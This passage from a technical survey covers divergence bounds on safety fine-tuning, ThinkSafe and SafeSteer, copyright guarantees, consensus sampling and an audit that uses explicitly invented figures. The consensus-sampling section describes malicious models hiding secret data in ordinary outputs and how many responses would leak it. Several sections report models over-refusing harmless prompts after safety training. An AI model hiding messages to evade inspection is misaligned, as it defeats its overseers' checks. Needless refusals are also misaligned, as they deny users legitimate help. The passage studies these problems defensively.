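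Young predicts that some of the tax will shrink in larger models. Unrelated abilities overlap with safety only because they share a limited number of dimensions, and m such abilities contribute about m/d to the tax rate, where d is the number of dimensions. With 100 abilities and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.024. Young expects other overlaps, such as those with persuasive writing and chemistry, to remain at any size because the same knowledge serves harmful and harmless ends. Measuring the angles before training would test these predictions, but Young reports no such measurements and says that the earlier findings the theory fits are not evidence for it.

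### When two sets of training data conflict

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, locate the conflict in the training data. They consider a developer who fine-tunes a safe model on a new task and mixes in safety examples with weight λ. They prove that the loss of performance on the task is at most

λ · Σ (share of the safety prompts) · KL(safety answers‖task answers)

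where the sum runs over prompts that appear in both datasets. If the datasets share no prompts, the limit is zero.

The two datasets can conflict when they share a prompt. Suppose the locked-house question appears equally often in both, every answer to it in the task data recommends a locksmith, every answer in the safety data is a refusal, and λ = 1. The best compromise is to give each answer half the time, which puts the model ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the task data on that prompt.

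Despite the paper's title, its theorems give only upper limits on the losses, so they don't prove that any trade-off is unavoidable. The zero limit also holds only if the model can learn the right answers to one set of prompts without changing its answers to another, which it fails to do when catastrophic forgetting occurs.

In their experiments on Llama-2-7B, training on code conflicted less with the "safety" data than training on general instructions did, as the theorem suggests. But the safety data came from Orca, a general instruction set, and the researchers measured how well the model fitted that data rather than whether it refused harmful requests, so the results support the claim about overlapping data but provide little evidence about safety.

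### Is divergence a price?

The ability a model loses per nat of divergence varies widely, so a developer can't calculate the loss from the size of the move alone. In the results of Chen, Razin and colleagues, Qwen lost 4.7 points per nat after self-SFT on MMLU, while Llama lost 0.02 points per nat after SFT on Countdown, a difference of more than 200-fold. Llama moved 70.6 nats under GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing. Divergence is more useful as a warning sign when a developer compares runs of similar training on the same task, but even then the developer needs test scores to find out what the model has lost.

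The minimum divergence is an even poorer guide to the damage, since interventions with the same safety gain can have very different side effects. Fine-tuning that moves a model tens of nats when 0.1 nats could have met the safety target may well harm the model, but the target did not require such a large move.

Divergence is linked to forgetting only when the intervention trains the model. A filter or best-of-n sampler leaves the weights unchanged, so it can move the output distribution by any amount on one kind of prompt without making the model worse at anything else. It can still reduce performance on the prompts where it operates, for example by rejecting a correct answer.

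## Can the bounds guide the design of safety methods?

Developers can design safety methods around the minimum divergence, even though it is a poor guide to how much ability a model will lose. They can use the inequalities to choose training data close to the base model, to limit the influence of an untrusted model, and to work out how much of a measured change the safety target required. The inequalities don't show how to train a model that reaches the target, and methods based on them rely on steps that the theory doesn't cover.

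### Training on the model's own safe answers

Safety training data often comes from a second model, the teacher, whose responses are filtered for safety. Let T be the distribution of the teacher's accepted responses. By the identity for harmless models, a model that imitates T perfectly moves −ln(1 − p) + KL(T‖S) nats, where S is the safe-conditioned distribution. The second term is the extra divergence from using a teacher.

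In the locked-house example, suppose the teacher refuses 80% of the time, gives the locksmith advice 10% of the time, and asks about ownership 10% of the time. KL(T‖S) is then 1.192 nats, so a model that imitates the teacher moves 1.415 nats instead of the minimum of 0.223. The formula doesn't depend on the teacher's size, so a teacher of the same size as the student can be just as far away as one of a different size.

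Lee and colleagues therefore generate the data from the model that they want to make safer. Sampling directly from the model and filtering would give S, but a model that nearly always complies with a harmful request produces few responses that pass. Their method, ThinkSafe, works around this in three steps:

1. For each harmful prompt, it adds an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse, then samples a response. For benign prompts, it samples without the instruction.
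2. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, removes the responses that it judges unsafe.
3. The model trains on the remaining responses, paired with the original prompts.

The instruction raises the acceptance rate but also moves the target away from S, because it makes refusals more likely relative to other safe answers. If the instruction produced the teacher's proportions in the example above, the model's own data would be as far from S as the teacher's. Lee and colleagues prove that this distortion is at most the order-2 Rényi divergence from S, which is 1.642 nats in the example. On average, ThinkSafe's targets are closer than a teacher's if the teacher's extra divergence over all prompts exceeds the distortion from the instruction.

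The ThinkSafe paper measured perplexity instead of either quantity. Perplexity is low when the base model assigns high probability to the tokens of the training data. On Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for the teacher-based dataset STAR-1. This is only indirect evidence of a small KL divergence, because repetitive data can also have a low perplexity. In the locked-house example, always recommending a locksmith gives an average negative log probability of 0.916 under the base model, lower than the 1.197 for S, but its KL divergence from the base model is about four times that of S.

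The table shows results before and after ThinkSafe training. The third column is the two-outcome formula applied to the change in the harm rate. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts refused on XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution. The reasoning score is the average of four maths and science benchmarks.

| Qwen3 model | Harm rate on HarmBench | Minimum average KL | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
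|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 0.17 | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| 1.7B | 52.7% → 28.7% | 0.12 | 1.2% → 2.0% | 64.9 → 64.4 |
| 4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.21 | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| 8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.18 | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| 14B | 29.9% → 6.3% | 0.17 | 1.6% → 2.4% | 82.6 → 82.1 |
| 32B | 35.7% → 10.5% | 0.17 | 1.6% → 4.4% | 82.7 → 82.9 |

Harm fell substantially at every size, while reasoning changed little or improved. Over-refusal rose at every size, but by no more than 2.8 points. By contrast, training Qwen3-0.6B on fixed refusals with almost no reasoning made it refuse 83.6% of the harmless prompts.

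Other comparisons give the theory mixed support. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it on data from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size. This fits the claim that a teacher's size does not determine the mismatch. But on Qwen3-8B, data from a far larger teacher improved reasoning slightly more than ThinkSafe did. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 made the model safer than ThinkSafe did, but with a loss of about three points in reasoning.

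ThinkSafe was also much faster than online training. On Qwen3-0.6B, it took about 3 hours, including data generation, while GRPO took 21. ThinkSafe had a better safety score than GRPO and a slightly lower reasoning score. A variant that replaced imitation of benign answers with a per-token penalty on KL(P‖Q) improved both of ThinkSafe's scores and took 24 minutes longer.

### Where the theory stops short

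The target distribution closest to the original model's did not produce the safest model. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own filtered responses, generated without the refusal instruction, its safety score rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. The score averages three harm rates and over-refusal, so lower is better. ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%.

The filtering procedure explains much of this failure. It sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁵, or 59% when p = 0.1, 3% when p = 0.5 and 0.001% when p = 0.9. Most of the training data therefore came from prompts that the model already handled safely, where S and the base model are nearly the same. The theorem, however, assumes that every prompt keeps its weight in training. A fairer test would keep sampling until each prompt had a safe response.

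The trained model may also differ from the target. Lee and colleagues prove that if the target's KL divergence from the trained model is δ nats, the filter rejects at most 1 − e^(−δ) of the trained model's responses. This guarantees an improvement only if δ is below −ln(1 − p), the minimum divergence needed to remove the harm. For a prompt with a harm rate of 35%, δ must be below 0.43 nats over the whole response. The theory doesn't ensure that training on a limited dataset achieves this.

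The theory gives a good reason to prefer the model's own data, especially on benign prompts, where ThinkSafe targets S exactly. But the drop in harm depended on the refusal instruction, which moves the target away from the theoretical optimum.

### Restricting the penalty to safety tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model to supervise itself, but aims to confine the change to a few tokens. The method first finds a "refusal direction", the typical difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding this direction to the activations at one layer creates a teacher that refuses almost everything, including the question "Who is Larry Page?"

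They then compare the teacher's next-token probabilities with the base model's throughout the teacher's refusals. The 50 tokens that most often rank among those with the largest increases become the safety tokens. Finally, the student writes answers to 100 harmful prompts, and training minimises the following sum at each position:

Σ over the 50 safety tokens v of Q(v) · ln(Q(v)/T(v))

where Q(v) and T(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v.

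Unlike the KL divergence in the bounds, this sum measures distance from the teacher instead of the base model, so minimising it moves the student away from its starting point. It also leaves out most of the vocabulary, so it can be negative. A full KL divergence is lowest when the student matches the teacher, but each term x · ln(x/t), where x is the student's probability for a token and t is the teacher's, is lowest at x = t/e, or about 0.37t. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the term for that token is lowest when the student gives it 0.33.

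This property may help by restraining the total probability of the safety tokens. When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to sum to one, which makes the sum a true KL divergence, attacks succeeded less often on three of the four models, but general ability fell on all four. The largest drop was 4.8 points, on Llama-3.2-3B. They explain that rescaling removes this restraint, so the safety tokens can crowd out other words.

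| Model | Successful attacks | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

These models were already fairly safe. The improvement in Qwen3-4B requires an average shift of only 0.009 nats, so the safety target itself gave little reason to expect a loss of ability. Applying the penalty to the whole vocabulary lowered the average maths and coding score of Llama-3.2-3B from 44.9 to 41.1, which is better evidence for restricting the penalty. The student also did not learn the teacher's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

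The bounds suggest a further refinement. The smallest change that makes safety tokens more likely keeps the probabilities of all other tokens in their original proportions. SafeSteer's loss does not enforce this, because it leaves out those tokens.

The choice of tokens also matters. When Li and colleagues selected them from the base model's responses instead of the teacher's, the list was mostly line breaks. Training on that list raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 1% to 75% on one benchmark.

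### A copyright guarantee from max-divergence

Developers can also use a divergence cap to stop a model from reproducing its training data. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) limits how far a model can diverge from an "access-free" model, which never saw the protected work, instead of from the base model.

A model Q is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work C,

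max-divergence of Q from the model trained without C ≤ k

They measure k in bits, each equal to 0.693 nats. Since no response can be more than 2^k times as likely as under the access-free model, the same limit holds for any set of responses E:

Q(E) ≤ 2^k · (access-free model's probability of E)

Let E be the set of texts substantially similar to a protected poem. If the access-free model would write one by coincidence once in a billion attempts, a model with k = 10 would write one at most about once in a million.

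Training a separate model without each work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues train only two. They split the data so that each protected work appears in just one half, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the two halves. The final model gives each response a probability proportional to the smaller of q₁(y) and q₂(y). These minimums add up to 1 − TV(q₁, q₂), so rescaling them gives

k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV(q₁, q₂))

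At least one of the two models never saw any given work, so the guarantee covers them all.

In one example, each model recites a different memorised work half the time and otherwise follows the same distribution. Taking the minimum removes both works and leaves only the shared distribution, with k equal to 1 bit. If we treat the memorised work as the harmful output, this shared distribution is the safe-conditioned distribution of either model. The method finds it without anyone identifying what the models memorised.

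Computing these minimums over all possible texts is hard, so Vyas and colleagues also give a version based on rejection sampling. It draws a response from any model, such as one trained on all the data, and accepts it if that model's probability for the response is at most 2^k times the probability under each access-free model. If a share ν of draws is accepted, the output is near access-free with at most k + log₂(1/ν) bits. With k = 5 and half of the draws accepted, the bound is 6 bits, so no response is more than 64 times as likely as under any access-free model.

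### Copying within the guarantee

Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-free models can still reproduce their training data word for word. The inequality is correct, but it covers one prompt at a time, and k can be very large for some prompts.

Suppose a training method stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. Given that description, q₁ always recites the work, while q₂, which never saw the work, has only a tiny chance of writing it. The work is the only response that both models can give, so rescaling the minimum of their probabilities gives it a probability of 1. The total variation between q₁ and q₂ is almost 1 on that prompt, which makes k enormous. The formula for k therefore shows the problem, but a user who knows only the general guarantee would have no warning.

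Small leaks add up across prompts, so keeping k small on every prompt does not solve the problem. Suppose the access-free model answers a prompt by tossing a fair coin. With k = 0.1, another model can make heads 53.6% likely, and a user can tell which side it favours with roughly 99% confidence after about 1,000 tosses. A model could encode each bit of its training data this way. Cohen proves that, for any positive k, some near access-free model lets a user reconstruct the whole dataset with more than 99% probability. The number of queries grows at most polynomially in the dataset's length and 1/k.

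Cohen's alternative definition covers everything a user does with the model, including repeated prompts and later editing. It compares the real world with a "clean room", where the developer removed a protected work and everything derived from it before training. A user is β-blameless if they would copy in the clean room with probability at most β, whichever work the developer removes. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies a protected work in the real world with probability at most κ.

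Cohen proves that differential privacy can provide this protection if no more than one item in the dataset derives from any protected work. The limit is approximately

κ ≈ e^ε · β · N

where ε is the privacy parameter and N is the number of protected works the dataset draws on. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a β of one in a billion limits the risk of copying to about 3%. At one in a million, the formula gives a value above 1, so the bound is vacuous. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest, and accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings.

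### Sampling where several models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea of taking the minimum to a group of models, some of which may be malicious. They are particularly concerned with harm that no inspection of the output can reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary image. The developer assumes that at least s of the models are safe but need not know which ones. The algorithm works as follows:

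1. Pick a model at random and draw a response y.
2. Calculate the probability of y under every model.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of them all, and accept y with the resulting probability.
4. If y is rejected, try again. After R rejections, abstain.

In the example below, three models answer the locked-house question, and the developer assumes that two of them are safe.

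| Response | Safe model A | Safe model B | Unsafe model C | Average of two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, call a locksmith" | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.2000 |
| "Is it your house?" | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.1500 |
| "Sorry, I can't help" | 0.199 | 0.299 | 0 | 0.0995 |
| Lock-picking instructions | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.0010 |

The last column gives the chance that a single round returns each response. The entries add up to Z = 0.4505, so a round ends in rejection 55% of the time. With R = 5, the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)⁵, or about 5%, and gives the lock-picking instructions about 0.21% of the time. A system that picked a model at random would give them 30% of the time.

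The general guarantee is

harm rate ≤ R · (average harm rate of the s safest models)

which is 0.5% in the example. To prove it, note that the average of the s smallest probabilities for a response is never more than the average over any particular s models, including the safest ones. Adding up over the harmful responses limits the harm in one round, and R rounds can multiply it by at most R. The same argument works for any set of responses, so nobody has to define harm in advance. In the terms of the earlier sections, no response can become more than R times as likely as under the average of the safe models.

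The system abstains often when the safe models rarely give the same responses. Kalai and colleagues define the overlap of two models as the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models of which two are safe, an overlap of 0.2 limits the abstention rate to 0.9^R. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% then requires R = 44, which also allows a harm rate up to 44 times that of the safe models. Overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text, even between two harmless models, so the method suits short, constrained answers better.

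The image experiment avoided this difficulty. Both safe sources were the same image model, and a third source hid a 20-digit card number in its images. On 30 prompts with R = 4, the system never abstained and returned no image with a hidden number. This shows that the algorithm works when the safe models agree perfectly, but it gives little evidence about how the algorithm would work with models from different developers.

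The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues prove that each response reveals at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, or 2.3 bits when R = 4. The card number takes up 67 bits, so an attacker would need about 29 responses to extract it. The method does not help when the same malicious prompt defeats every model, because even the safest models then have a high harm rate.

#### Removing abstention

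*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. After R rejections, it selects one of the rejected responses, using the probabilities it has already calculated. The limit on harm becomes

R · (average harm rate of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the chance that a response selected in this way is harmful. The paper argues that the new term is negligible because Z is positive and (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But Z can be positive and still tiny. If Z = 0.001 and R = 10, the system has to use a rejected response 99% of the time. In the locked-house example with R = 1, it always returns its only draw, so its harm rate is 30%, the same as picking a model at random.

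In tests with simulated unsafe models, 82.9% of the new method's outputs came from safe models, compared with 20.4% for consensus sampling. The figure for consensus sampling is low largely because it abstained 71.8% of the time. It returned a response from an unsafe model about 8% of the time, compared with 17% for the new method. The new method is therefore less safe by this measure, but more useful when any answer is better than none.

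### A worked audit with invented figures

Developers can also use the bounds to check an intervention after the fact. An audit has four steps:

1. Divide the test prompts into classes and choose a judge that labels responses as harmful or harmless.
2. Sample from both models on the same prompts, with the same settings, and estimate p and q for each class.
3. Calculate the minimum, kl(q, p).
4. Measure KL(Q‖P) over whole responses drawn from the modified model, adding up the exact divergence at each token, and subtract the minimum.

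The minimum applies to whatever the judge flags, rightly or wrongly. All the figures below are invented.

| Prompt class (invented data) | p | q | Minimum KL | Measured KL | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 2.40 | 1.59 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.006 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| Ordinary requests | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | near 0 | 0.35 | about 0.35 |

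On disguised requests, the model's output distribution moved 0.90 nats, but the model became hardly any safer. More training of the same kind would probably not be worth the effort, and the developer should check whether the training data includes disguised requests.

On ambiguous requests, the excess is large, and the developer can look for its cause by dividing the harmless responses into refusals and answers. Suppose refusals rose from 5% to 60% and harmless answers fell from 85% to 39%. The divergence between the two models over the three groups is 1.16 nats. Of the 1.90 nats measured, the lower harm rate required 0.07, the shift from answers to refusals added 1.09, and changes within the groups, such as new wording, added the other 0.74. The main problem is over-refusal, which the developer could address by adding answers to ambiguous requests to the training data.

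Most of the excess on direct requests may not be real. The minimum of 0.81 nats assumes that every prompt in the class has a harm rate of 0.60. If half of the prompts have a rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.21, the average is still 0.60, but lowering every prompt to 0.02 takes an average of at least 2.29 nats. Nearly all of the measured 2.40 nats would then be necessary. Developers should therefore estimate the harm rate for each prompt where practical, especially when it may be close to 1.

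A measured KL well below the minimum suggests a mistake, since no model can have a KL below the bound. For example, the developer may have used different prompts for the two measurements, or reported an average per token instead of a total per response.

Sampling error matters most for the ordinary requests. If a model gives no harmful responses in n independent samples, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate p is about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one harmful response more than 95% of the time. With 3,000 samples, the limit on p is 0.001, so the minimum for removing the harm is at most 0.001 nats. This is precise enough to show that almost all of the measured 0.35 nats is excess. The uncertainty is much larger in a test as small as the 30 image prompts, for which Kalai and colleagues give an upper limit of 12% on the unsafe rate, using a slightly stricter two-sided interval.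 At that rate, the minimum would be 0.13 nats.

The same 3,000 samples cannot show whether ordinary requests became safer. If training cut the harm rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, both models would probably produce no harmful responses in the test. To show with 95% confidence that the new rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 responses, none of them harmful.
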